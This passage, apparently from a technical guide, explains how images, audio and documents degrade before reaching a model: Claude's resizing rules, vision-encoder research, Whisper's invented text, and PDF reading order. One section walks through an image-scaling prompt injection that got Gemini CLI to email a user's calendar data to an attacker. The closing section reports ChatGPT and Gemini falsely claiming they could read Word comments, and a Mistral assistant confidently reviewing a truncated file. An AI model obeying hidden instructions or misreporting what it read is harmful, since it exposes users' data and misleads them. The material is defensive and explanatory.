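tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image and 2,576 pixels along the longer side. All other Claude models accept 1,568 of each. The scanned page would cost 92 × 118 = 10,856 tokens, so every Claude model receives a smaller copy.

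If only the length limit applied, the letters would shrink to about 16 pixels in the newer models and 10 in the others. But Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* guide warns that the token limit decides the final size of nearly all photographs and screenshots. Running the published rule on the scanned page gives the following sizes, with LLaVA-1.5 for comparison:

| Version of the page | Size in pixels | Share of original pixels | Height of the letter *x* |
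|---|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 2,550 × 3,300 | 100% | 20 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,688 × 2,184 | 44% | 13 pixels |
| Other Claude models | 952 × 1,232 | 14% | 7.5 pixels |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 260 × 336 | 1% | 2 pixels |

Letters 13 pixels high are easy to read, and at 7.5 pixels they are small but usually legible. At 2 pixels there is no room for the strokes that distinguish an *e* from a *c*. Each of LLaVA-1.5's patches would cover a square of the page almost half an inch on each side, the height of nearly three lines of text. The model could still recognise a printed page and guess plausibly at its contents.

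Other companies have similar limits. In an example from Cohere's *image inputs* guide, the system shrinks a picture of 10,000 by 20,000 pixels to 1,024 by 2,048 and cuts it into tiles of 512 by 512. Under the same rule, the letters on the scanned page would be about 12 pixels high. Software built to read text can keep more detail. Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions*, which covers the company's older Vision service and not its Gemini models, notes that reading text takes more resolution than other tasks. The service shrinks images for text recognition only above 75 million pixels, so the scanned page, which has 8.4 million, would stay at full size.

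These limits change quickly. In October 2025, Anthropic still scaled down any image with a side longer than 1,568 pixels or above roughly 1,600 tokens, and told developers that larger uploads would be slower without improving the results. The current guide recommends the higher resolution for dense documents and screenshots.

By default, the Claude models resize oversized images without an error message. Even if the resized image is legible, this can lead to wrong coordinates. The older models shrink a screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to 1,456 by 819, then give a button's position in the smaller image. A program that clicks at those coordinates on the original screen will miss the button. An A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels is within the older models' length limit but exceeds their token limit, so it also shrinks, to 924 by 1,307. Anthropic describes this as the most common cause of misplaced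 coordinates.

Developers can prevent the silent resizing with an optional setting that makes the system reject an oversized image and report the largest size that would fit. Anthropic made rejection standard for screenshots from its tools for operating a computer or browser. The setting doesn't work for PDF files, because Anthropic's servers convert the pages to images at a size the user can't control.

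Another remedy is to divide the page. If the user cuts the scan into three strips of 2,550 by 1,100 pixels, each strip uses 92 × 40 = 3,680 tokens, and the newer Claude models take it at full resolution. In total, the three strips use more than twice as many tokens as the shrunken page. A version of LLaVA-1.5 automatically divides an image into up to six tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, which CLIP encodes separately. Cutting can separate things that belong together, so the developers also supply a small copy of the whole image. Adding this copy raised the score on one broad test from 31.9 to 35.1.

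### When the smaller copy shows something else

Shrinking an image usually just blurs it, but it can also reveal content that people miss in the original. In a harmless example, *SemVink* (2025) tested vision-language models on optical illusions that hide a large shape among many small details. The models found the shape once the researchers shrank the picture. A person can get the same effect by stepping back from the screen.

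A less intuitive cause is aliasing, which happens when software samples a fine pattern too coarsely. For example, a picture of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, looks grey from a distance. If software halves the width by keeping every second pixel, it keeps stripes of only one colour, so the copy is solid black or solid white. A pattern that repeats every *p* pixels is preserved only if the samples are less than *p*/2 apart. Otherwise the copy contains a different pattern, which can be much coarser than any in the original. Striped shirts sometimes show such false patterns on television. Better resizing methods weaken the effect by averaging neighbouring pixels before sampling.

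In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that attackers can hide instructions to a model in images that look harmless at full size. The instructions become readable once an AI system has shrunk the images. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in the data that a model processes, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

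In the main demonstration, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, which then emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. Besides the hidden text, the attack relied on the assistant's connection to Zapier, a service that links different apps. The researchers had set up this connection with a default configuration that approved every action automatically, so the assistant did not ask first. The attack also worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, an AI agent from another company. Trail of Bits expects many more systems to be vulnerable.

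The attack depends on the user and the model receiving different pictures. Gemini CLI showed no preview. Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size original, so a user who checked it would have been falsely reassured.

Trail of Bits first recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a system has to transform an image, it should show the user the version that the model receives, including in command-line tools and programming interfaces. The company advises against looking for the safest resizing method, since the problem is not limited to the common ones. It considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text inside an image can trigger a sensitive action.

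A preview would also help against accidents. Someone who saw the scanned page at 260 by 336 pixels would know immediately not to trust the model's summary of it. However, a preview can only show the effect of resizing, not what happens afterwards, when the encoder replaces the picture with embeddings.

### Where visual detail gets lost

Researchers disagree about how much detail the encoder loses and how much reaches the language model without affecting the answer. Changing the question can't recover detail the encoder has lost, so developers would need a better encoder to keep it. When the detail reaches the language model but goes unused, more training or a hint about where to look might be enough.

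Tong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eyes Wide Shut?* that the encoder is at fault. They searched two large image collections for pairs that look clearly different but have nearly the same CLIP embedding. A pair qualified if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in the reference encoder, Meta's DINOv2, which learned from images without any text. They then wrote 300 simple questions about the differences in 150 pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right.

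A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing between two options would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 and the other open models scored below 25%. GPT-4V and Gemini, the strongest models of the time, did better, but GPT-4V was still more than 50 percentage points behind people. A model could score below the level of guessing if it can't tell the two images apart, because it would give the same answer for both and get the pair wrong whenever the correct answers differ.

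Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine types, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and text, and tested ten CLIP-type encoders on matching such images to short descriptions. Larger encoders and more training data clearly helped with only two types, colour and the state of an object. The best encoder averaged 39.3%, while the one in LLaVA-1.5 averaged 20.0% and got none of the 15 orientation pairs right. LLaVA-1.5 itself tended to do badly on the same types of question as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7. This is fairly weak evidence because there are only nine types, and some questions may be harder for every kind of model.

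Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, argue that the larger problem is in the language model. They compared complete vision-language models with the encoders inside them. In one task, the first image has a dot on it, the second image shows the same scene under different light or from another angle, and the model has to choose which of four dots marks the same point. To test the encoder alone, the researchers took the embedding of the patch under each dot and picked the option with the highest cosine similarity to the reference. To test the complete model, they asked it the question in words. They also repeated this with a blank image. The results for CLIP were as follows:

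| Task | CLIP alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the same point in a scene | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Matching the same part of similar objects | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Judging which object is closer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Matching art styles | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Finding the different object | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

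On most of these tasks, the complete model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. DINOv2 showed an even larger gap, scoring 81.9% on the first task by itself and 17.0% as part of a complete model.

Fu and colleagues then looked for where the information disappears. They repeated the patch comparison on the connector's output and on each layer of the language model, and found that the information was mostly still there, apart from some sharp drops in the last layer. This suggests that the connector is not the main cause, although the changes that Li and colleagues measured there may matter for other tasks. Rewording the prompt didn't seem to be the solution either, since training prompt embeddings on 1,000 examples of a task improved the results only slightly. On most tasks, training the language model further helped more than training the encoder or the connector further.

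One objection is that the two tests aren't equally hard. The researchers knew which patches to compare, chose a suitable comparison for each task, and trained an additional network for judging distance, whereas the language model had to work out from the question what to compare. The information may well be in the embeddings, but that doesn't mean it is easy to use.

The two papers are also more compatible than they first appear. On the first task, CLIP alone scored 53.2% and DINOv2 81.9%, so CLIP does seem to lose detail that another encoder keeps. The complete model then failed to use most of what CLIP had kept. Tong and colleagues also compared CLIP's overall embeddings of two images, while LLaVA receives a separate embedding for each patch. Two images can have nearly identical overall embeddings and still differ in some of their patch embeddings. The LLaVA developers found a hint of this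 when they took the patch embeddings from CLIP's last layer instead of the one before it. Accuracy on science questions fell by about one percentage point, and they suspected that the last layer concentrates on the image as a whole.

Later studies mostly support the view that vision-language models fail to use information they have. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that CLIP's output is ready for the language model to use. When they weakened that output by blocking the exchange of information between image patches, the language model largely made up for the loss. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found that models are bad at judging the slant of a textured surface, even though a simple formula could recover the slant from Qwen2.5-VL's image embeddings, explaining 98.8% of the variation in one measure of it. Similar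 tests on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Chameleon also suggested that the failure occurs in the step from vision to language.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) explains this with the hypothesis that vision-language models turn what is in a picture into words early on and then work with the words. This is efficient for a dog or a chair but fails for an odd shape that has no name. The models did much better on things with names than on things without them, even though their internal numbers contained enough information in both cases. Teaching them made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. The hypothesis would also explain why models do poorly at the tasks in the table above, which involve things that usually have no name, such as a particular point on a wall.

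If the information is there, it should be possible to make a model use it without retraining. Liu et al. (2026) did this in *Seeing but Not Believing* by highlighting the parts of the image that the model's deeper layers had marked as relevant, which improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models. But adding visual information doesn't always help, because *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that some of what the language model carries through its layers makes its perception worse.

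Most of this evidence comes from probes, small programs that researchers train to read information from a model's internal numbers. A probe can find patterns that the model never uses. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites recent work showing that probes can overstate how much a model relies on the image unless researchers also test the model without the image. Fu and colleagues ran their models on blank images, which makes their result more convincing than a probe alone would be.

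### What newer models score

Much of this research used models that are now old, and newer ones are considerably better at some of the same skills. *Lost in Space?* (2026) tested simple spatial relations within one image, such as whether one object is to the left of another. BLIP-2, from 2023, averaged 46.8%, while Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 93.2%. Comparing two images is still harder. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 85.3% on questions about one object and 76.0% on questions about two. The models had even more trouble working out how the camera had moved between two images, especially when it moved towards the scene or combined several movements.

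High scores can also be misleading if a model has learned the answers from its training data. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested this with classic visual illusions, such as two lines of equal length that look different. Models have learned the standard answers from many written descriptions, and many models kept giving those answers even after the pictures were changed to make them wrong. The paper lists low input resolution and reliance on familiar text as possible causes. A model that does this will look accurate on every unaltered illusion, so a test needs altered pictures to show whether the image influences the answer at all.

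## How Whisper turns speech into text and when it invents words

Developers can attach a sound encoder to a language model, much as they would an image encoder. However, it is often simpler to convert speech to text first, and many do this with Whisper, a free speech recogniser from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and the accompanying transcripts (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Some newer recognisers are more accurate, but Whisper is still very popular. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that the large-v3 version has about 4.6 million downloads a month, eight times as many as its nearest open rival.

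Whisper transcribes clear speech well, but when a recording contains no speech, it often produces a fluent sentence that nobody said. Nothing in the transcript distinguishes that sentence from the rest.

### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of air pressure measurements, called samples. Suppose someone leaves a four-second voice message, and the phone records 48,000 samples a second. Whisper processes the message in five steps:

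| Step | Result | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Resample to 16,000 samples a second | 64,000 numbers | All sound above 8,000 hertz |
| Pad with zeros to 30 seconds | 480,000 numbers | Nothing, but 26 seconds of silence get added |
| Compute a spectrogram | 80 × 3,000 numbers | The exact shape of the sound wave and small differences in pitch |
| Combine neighbouring time steps | 1,500 positions | Possibly some fine timing |
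| Generate text | A few words | Tone of voice, speaker and background sounds |

The first step, resampling to 16,000 samples a second, removes frequencies above 8,000 hertz (cycles per second) because the samples are too far apart to capture them. Shrinking a picture loses fine stripes for the same reason. Speech is still easy to understand without the higher frequencies, although sounds like *s* and *f* lose part of their hiss. Many telephone calls have only 8,000 samples a second, and resampling them to 16,000 doesn't restore the frequencies the phone line removed.

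A spectrogram is a table that shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency and at each moment. To compute it, the software goes through the recording in windows of 25 milliseconds, each starting 10 milliseconds after the last, so 30 seconds of sound give 3,000 windows. In each window it measures the energy in 80 frequency bands (128 in large-v3). The bands follow the mel scale, which approximates how people perceive pitch. A common formula for it is

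*m* = 2595 log₁₀(1 + *f*/700),

where *f* is the frequency in hertz. This puts 1,000 hertz at 1,000 and 8,000 hertz at about 2,840. If the bands are evenly spaced on this scale, about a third of them cover the lowest eighth of the frequencies, which matters a lot for speech. At the top of the range the bands are wide, and two tones in the same band look the same. Finally, the software takes the logarithm of each energy value so that quiet sounds don't vanish next to loud ones.

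The encoder begins with two small layers that combine neighbouring windows. The second layer moves forward two windows at a time, which leaves 1,500 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds. A transformer turns these into embeddings. The decoder, a second transformer, generates the text one token at a time and draws on the embeddings through cross-attention, as Flamingo does with images.

Whisper transcribes longer recordings in successive 30-second windows. It can give the decoder the text from the previous window as context, so a mistake in one window can affect the next.

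### Why silence leads to invented words

Radford and colleagues describe the decoder as a language model that is conditioned on audio. At each step it estimates

*P*(next token | audio, text so far).

Whisper assigns most of the probability to a word that is clear in the audio. During silence, such as padding or a pause, its estimate depends mainly on what transcripts usually contain. Most transcripts in the training data contained sentences, and silence provides no sound that would make a sentence improbable.

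OpenAI trained Whisper on some of the available segments without speech, teaching the decoder to predict a special "no speech" marker for them. Radford and colleagues found that the marker's probability alone was not reliable enough, so they added a second condition. Whisper treats a segment as silent only if the marker has a probability above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the generated text is below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37% per token. This rule fails when the decoder gives a stock phrase a high probability, because the phrase then stays in the transcript even if the marker indicates silence.

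An early version of Whisper also guessed speakers' names, almost always incorrectly, because many of its training transcripts included names that could rarely be inferred from 30 seconds of audio. LLaVA's training similarly rewarded guesses about illegible details. OpenAI stopped Whisper from guessing names by briefly training it on transcripts without them, but acknowledged in the Whisper paper that the model sometimes produced text entirely unrelated to the audio, which researchers call hallucination.

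In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. It produced words or numbers for 40.3% of them. A quarter of these outputs were "thank you", and another tenth were "thanks for watching". Others were credits for volunteer subtitlers. These phrases suggest that much of the training data came from online videos, where subtitles often continue over music or silence at the end.

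The same researchers took 80 short recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds or silence before the speech, after it or both. With 1 second added, they detected loops or typical invented phrases in 0.3% of the transcripts. This rose to 11.9% with 10 seconds and 44.5% with 30 seconds. Silence had nearly as strong an effect as noise. Since the speech never changed, the additions must have caused the invented text. Part of the increase may come from recordings that became longer than 30 seconds, for which Whisper has to link several windows.

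The amount of padding doesn't fully explain when Whisper invents words, though. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended speech-free recordings to a fixed length, Whisper produced text for 52.1% of the 1-second clips, 11.6% of the 10-second clips and 62.3% of the 30-second clips, which needed no padding.

Published rates also depend on what researchers count as a hallucination. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counts any output and reports a rate of 99.97% for large-v3 on a collection of city sounds, but more than half of these outputs were just the word "so". Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 42 clips of near-silence. It produced output for every clip, but in 38.1% of cases the output was only punctuation. *Calm-Whisper* also tests an older type of recogniser on the city sounds. This type labels each short stretch of audio with a piece of text or a blank, so an empty transcript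 is a normal result. It produced text for only 13.52% of the clips, which supports the view that Whisper's decoder is a large part of the problem.

### Invented sentences in real conversations

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Whisper invents text when people do speak. The researchers used interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, a research collection. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it harder to speak, and the rest were a control group. The researchers cut almost 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from people with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group.

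The researchers ran the segments through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text often changed between runs, so they looked for segments whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", but the first transcript also included text about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second included text about sticks dipped in egg.

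The researchers confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that was the same both times. They judged 38% of the affected transcripts to be harmful:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes. One speaker described how the fire department rescued a father and a cat, and Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller".
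- 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health problems.
- 8% imitated video presenters, thanked viewers or linked to websites.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and other characteristics. They attribute it to pauses, since on average 41% of a segment from a person with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group.

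The link to pauses is fairly weak in these data. Among people with aphasia, the segments where Whisper invented words were 42.4% non-vocal, compared with 40.6% for the others. In the researchers' statistical model, which accounts for word count and the speaker's background, going from 15% to 41% non-vocal multiplies the odds of an invention by only an estimated 1.3 or so (e^(0.951 × 0.26)). The experiment with added sound is better evidence that pauses matter, because it changed nothing else.

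*Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024) brought the problem to wider attention in October 2024. For the Associated Press, Burke and Schellmann interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers, who said the invented text could include racial commentary and violent rhetoric. Their story also reported that Whisper had invented medical treatments and that OpenAI warned against using it in "high-risk domains", according to passages quoted in Mind Matters' *Despite OpenAI’s warnings, AI transcription use grows in medicine*. An invented treatment in a patient's notes is hard to notice later, and nobody can check it unless the hospital has kept the recording.

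One researcher told the Associated Press that 80% of the public-meeting transcripts he examined contained false text, according to *Hospitals adopt error-prone AI transcription tools despite warnings*. This seems to contradict the 1.4%, but a meeting consists of many segments. If each segment independently has a 1.4% chance of an invention, the chance of at least one in *n* segments is

1 − 0.986^*n*,

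which reaches 80% at *n* = 115. At 10 seconds per segment, that is a meeting of about 19 minutes.

The rate per segment also depends on how researchers cut the audio. Zolkepli searched transcripts of two collections of online recordings for loops and for words where a detector found no speech. He found them in 54.70% of the clips from AudioSet, but in only 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, whose creators had cut the audio to the parts with speech.

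OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and that December only 12 of the 187 segments still made it invent text. Koenecke and colleagues also tried these segments on services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. However, they had selected the segments because Whisper failed on them, so the other services could have failed on different audio. Newer recognisers from other companies do invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested four of them, including Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR, on noise without speech, and they produced text for 25–36% of the files.

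### How well the remedies work

The most common remedy is voice-activity detection, in which a separate program finds the speech in a recording and removes the rest before transcription. Another is to delete known invented phrases from the finished transcript. Barański and colleagues compared both on speech surrounded by other sounds. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds enough words.

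| Method | Transcripts with detected inventions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| WebRTC speech detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero speech detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Deleting loops and known phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero and deletion together | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers used the same list of phrases to delete inventions and to detect them. The word error rates are more informative, and they support combining a good speech detector with deletion. But even a good detector can do badly on sounds other than speech. Wang and colleagues cite a test on 50 types of everyday sound in which Silero was right about only 61% of the clips. Deletion can also remove things that people really said, so Barański and colleagues left common phrases off the list, including "thank you", the most frequent invention.

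Both remedies leave Whisper unchanged, so they help only where developers install them. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, has no setting for Whisper's own silence rule.

Other researchers, Wang and colleagues, have therefore changed the model. They looked for the cause of the hallucinations in the decoder's attention heads, which are parallel parts of a layer that each combine information from different positions. Switching off three of the 20 heads in every decoder layer lowered the hallucination rate on city sounds from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on clear speech from 2.12% to 3.57%. Retraining these heads instead, on 105 hours of noise with empty transcripts, lowered the hallucination rate to 15.51% and kept the word error rate close to the original, at 2.19%. When they retrained the whole decoder this way, it hardly ever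 produced text for noise, but its word error rate on speech was 100%.

That last result is an extreme case of a general risk. A model trained only on examples where the correct output is no text may also output nothing when someone speaks. Zolkepli found this in a version of Whisper that a Malaysian group had trained partly on sounds without speech. It produced words for only 16.7% of the near-silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3, but it also left out all the speech in 58% of clips with repeated words. It correctly transcribed 41.1% of a set of short spoken phrases, against 69.8% for large-v3. Ordinary accuracy tests on audiobooks, like the one Wang and colleagues used, may not reveal that a model misses speech in this way.

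Zolkepli collected phrases that Whisper tends to invent, had speech synthesisers say them, and added these recordings to the training data alongside music and noise with empty transcripts. The model then has to learn to tell from the sound whether someone said "thank you for watching". He compared 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced invented words in 31 pairs, and in 32 it improved recognition of phrases that were actually spoken. The best version produced words for 1 of the 42 near-silent clips and recognised 82.7% of the spoken phrases.

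This version still produced words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without speech, down from 99.9%. Zolkepli had selected many of these recordings because large-v3 failed on them, so the set was unusually hard. The new version also made more errors than the original across 58 languages. Zolkepli works for a company that develops speech models, and one of the company's synthesisers supplied some of the training data.

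It may be possible to reduce Whisper's inventions without retraining it. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simple classifier can use the encoder's internal numbers to predict when Whisper is likely to invent text. Adjusting these numbers while the model runs reduced the share of recordings without speech for which large-v3 invented text from 86.88% to 27.33%. So the encoder captures useful information about missing speech that the decoder doesn't use well, much as the vision-language models failed to use detail in their image embeddings.

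OpenAI reports that in an internal test on recordings with noise and silence, a transcription model it released in December 2025 produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than the second version of Whisper. OpenAI still offers the older Whisper through its programming interface, and anyone who has downloaded an open version can keep using it. Zolkepli also warns that other recognisers may inherit the problem, because their developers train them on Whisper's transcripts. Developers usually filter out the invented transcripts first, which leaves no training examples in which silence should produce no text. However, Wang and colleagues note that Distil-Whisper, which was trained this way, reportedly hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

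### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect transcript contains only part of what a listener would hear. A woman on a call might say "everything is fine" in a shaking voice while a man shouts in the background. The transcript doesn't include her tone, and it may omit the man's words or merge them with hers. It would probably also omit sounds such as a slamming door. If the recogniser picks up only her words, the transcript reads like that of an ordinary call.

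A transcript can include some information besides the words spoken. OpenAI offers a transcription model that labels who is speaking, but developers get the labels only if they request a particular output format. Tone is harder to put into words, because a label such as "angry" leaves out most of the detail and can be wrong.

A model that takes in sound directly can, in principle, respond to all of these things. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes such a model, a single network that processes text, images and audio. It could reply to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation. OpenAI now sells both GPT-Realtime-2, which takes in and produces speech, and GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which transcribes it (*OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*).

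It is less clear how much direct models gain in practice. The comparisons with transcripts described earlier gave mixed results, and audio models can receive the tone of voice without using it. Direct input also doesn't prevent inventions. Qwen2-Audio, a language model with an audio encoder, had the highest invention rate of the four systems in *Whisper-Aware LLM*, at 35.5%, even after additional training.

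### Filters that read only the transcript

Companies often use a separate program, called a filter, to check what users send to a model and what the model replies. If the filter was built for text, the easiest way to use it on speech is to give it a transcript. *论文专题讲解:GPT-4o System Card* (2025), a Chinese commentary on the system card, reports that OpenAI ran its existing text moderation on transcripts of what both the user and GPT-4o said. OpenAI also converted existing text-based safety tests into synthetic speech and mostly graded transcripts of the answers. This made it quick to cover many topics, but a synthetic voice is unlikely to sound like an angry or frightened caller.

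A filter that checks only the transcript can't judge anything the transcript omits. Two recordings with the same transcript get the same verdict, however good the filter is, so it couldn't distinguish the woman on the phone from someone who really is fine. The model itself may have received her shaking voice and responded to it. The filter can therefore approve a conversation that differs in important ways from the one that took place.

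Some of the risks OpenAI examined for GPT-4o depend on the voice itself, such as identifying a speaker or drawing conclusions about a person that the audio doesn't support. A transcript may show that the model guessed a speaker's age, but not whether the voice supported the guess.

Transcription errors can also cause false alarms. Koenecke and colleagues warn that institutions could flag people for violent statements that Whisper invented, and that spam detectors could react to invented website links. People with aphasia would be affected more often, because Whisper invents more text when transcribing their speech.

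Developers can test for this gap by recording the same sentence in a friendly and a threatening voice. If the recogniser gets the words right and the filter receives only the transcripts, the filter will classify both recordings the same way, because it needs the audio to tell them apart.

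## What documents lose on the way to a model

Much of a document's meaning depends on where the words are on the page. A number in a table is hard to interpret without its row and column headings, and a footnote only makes sense with the sentence it belongs to. A language model takes in text as one long sequence, so software first has to put the words on the page in order, and putting them in the wrong order can change the meaning even if every word is correct.

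### What a PDF file contains

Adobe designed the PDF format to make a page look the same on every screen and printer. A PDF file consists mostly of instructions to choose a font, go to a position and draw certain characters. It doesn't have to record which lines form a paragraph, which numbers share a table row or which column comes first. Tags can add this information, but many files don't have them. Even the spaces between words can be missing, because the file can start the next word a little further to the right instead.

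Suppose a medicine leaflet has two narrow columns, and its file contains six pieces of text. Positions are in points (1/72 of an inch) from the lower left corner of the page.

| Text | Distance from the left | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Children should take | 72 | 700 |
| half a tablet. Adults | 72 | 686 |
| should take | 72 | 672 |
| two tablets. Nobody | 320 | 700 |
| should take more than | 320 | 686 |
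| eight in a day. | 320 | 672 |

A person finishes the left column before starting the right one: "Children should take half a tablet. Adults should take two tablets. Nobody should take more than eight in a day." A simple program might instead sort the pieces from top to bottom and, at equal height, from left to right. It would then read straight across the page:

"Children should take two tablets. Nobody half a tablet. Adults should take more than should take eight in a day."

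All 20 words are still there. Most of the result is obviously scrambled, but the first sentence is grammatical and states a children's dose four times the correct one. A language model that uses this text to answer a question about children's doses could easily repeat the error.

A better program looks for the empty strip between the columns. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using such a rule to create training examples for OvisOCR2, a page-reading model from Alibaba. The rule divided the page into columns and took them from left to right, reading each from top to bottom. The same rule would ruin a table of medicines and doses by listing all the medicines before the doses. The developers avoided this by keeping each table's internal order, which they could do because they had generated the pages themselves and knew where the tables were. Software that receives a finished page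 has to distinguish columns of text from tables.

### Three ways to read a page

Software can extract the text layer, which is the characters stored in the file. It can also use optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies characters from their shapes in a picture, or give the model an image of the page, which an image encoder processes like any photograph.

| Method | Main advantage | What can get lost |
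|---|---|---|
| Text layer | Usually gets every character right, even in small print | Reading order, table structure, charts, handwriting |
| OCR | Works on scans and photographs | Unclear characters, reading order, most graphics |
| Page image | Keeps the layout and the graphics | Small print, if resizing or the encoder blurs it |

The text layer can also contain text that nobody sees on the page, such as white letters on a white background or a name under a black bar. A model that receives the text layer would get this hidden text, while one that receives only the image would not. A scanned page has no text layer unless someone adds one. Many scanning programs add one by running OCR and storing the result as invisible text behind the picture. If software later extracts this layer, the extracted text includes any OCR errors, with nothing to show where they came from.

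### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

In November 2022, a Russian chemist pointed out an odd phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", in an article about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. Electron microscopy is a real technique, but it has no vegetative version. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that nearly two dozen articles contained the phrase or a close variant by February 2025. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent research, suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959. "Vegetative" is in the left column of that article, directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right one, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

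In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the scanning error to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. They then gave several language models snippets of those papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

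The researchers compared these results with what is known about each model's training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. Witzenberger told Freethink, in *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, that the older models' behaviour helped to date the contamination. This inference is plausible but not certain, because GPT-3 is also more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of the rare phrases in their training data. The researchers couldn't settle the question by searching the data, because Common Crawl is millions of gigabytes and OpenAI doesn't disclose exactly what it used.

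Readers of Retraction Watch proposed a different explanation, a translation error. Scanning electron microscopy is a common technique, and the Persian words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Several facts support this explanation. Most of the articles that Magazinov first found had authors from Iran. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in 2017 and 2019, before GPT-3 existed. When the publisher MDPI corrected one article, it changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy".

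Snoswell and colleagues think both errors happened independently. This fits the evidence better than either explanation alone, since the translation error accounts for the early Iranian papers and the scanning error accounts for the way models continue the old articles. The phrase's rise in the 2020s is harder to explain. Some authors may have got it from a language model, but others could have copied it from earlier papers or made the same translation error.

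Human reviewers also missed the phrase, though they would probably have noticed a string of garbled characters. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater article in 2024, citing several problems. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another article as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that article was about cellulose from bacteria. It later issued a correction.

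### Files that only partly arrive

Parts of a document can also go missing before it reaches the model. Two users have described cases in which the assistant didn't tell them that anything was missing.

*GPT-5.2 Lies About Reading your Documents* (2025) describes a December 2025 test by an author at the University of Virginia, who asked ChatGPT whether it could read the comments in a Word file. ChatGPT said it could. The author then uploaded a short document with comments about a cat and her favourite toys, and asked for edits based on them. ChatGPT's reply was about dogs, which the comments never mentioned, and it admitted that it couldn't read the comments only when challenged. Google's Gemini 3 also wrongly said it could read them, though it seemed to do so after a challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the requested edits.

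The file format may be the cause. A modern Word file is a compressed folder that stores comments in a separate file from the main text. A program that extracts only the main text would leave out the comments, and the model would have no sign that they existed. The post doesn't establish that this happened. ChatGPT gave an explanation when asked, but a model's explanation of its own mistake is also generated text and can be wrong.

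The other case involved an assistant from the French company Mistral. Bryan (2026) describes in *Silent Truncation* how he asked it to review a technical document of about 243,000 characters. The system cut the document off mid-sentence after about 45,000 characters, so the model received only 19% of it. The model received the explanation of why a new software design was needed, but not the design itself, which came later. The assistant still wrote a confident review that seemed to cover the whole document.

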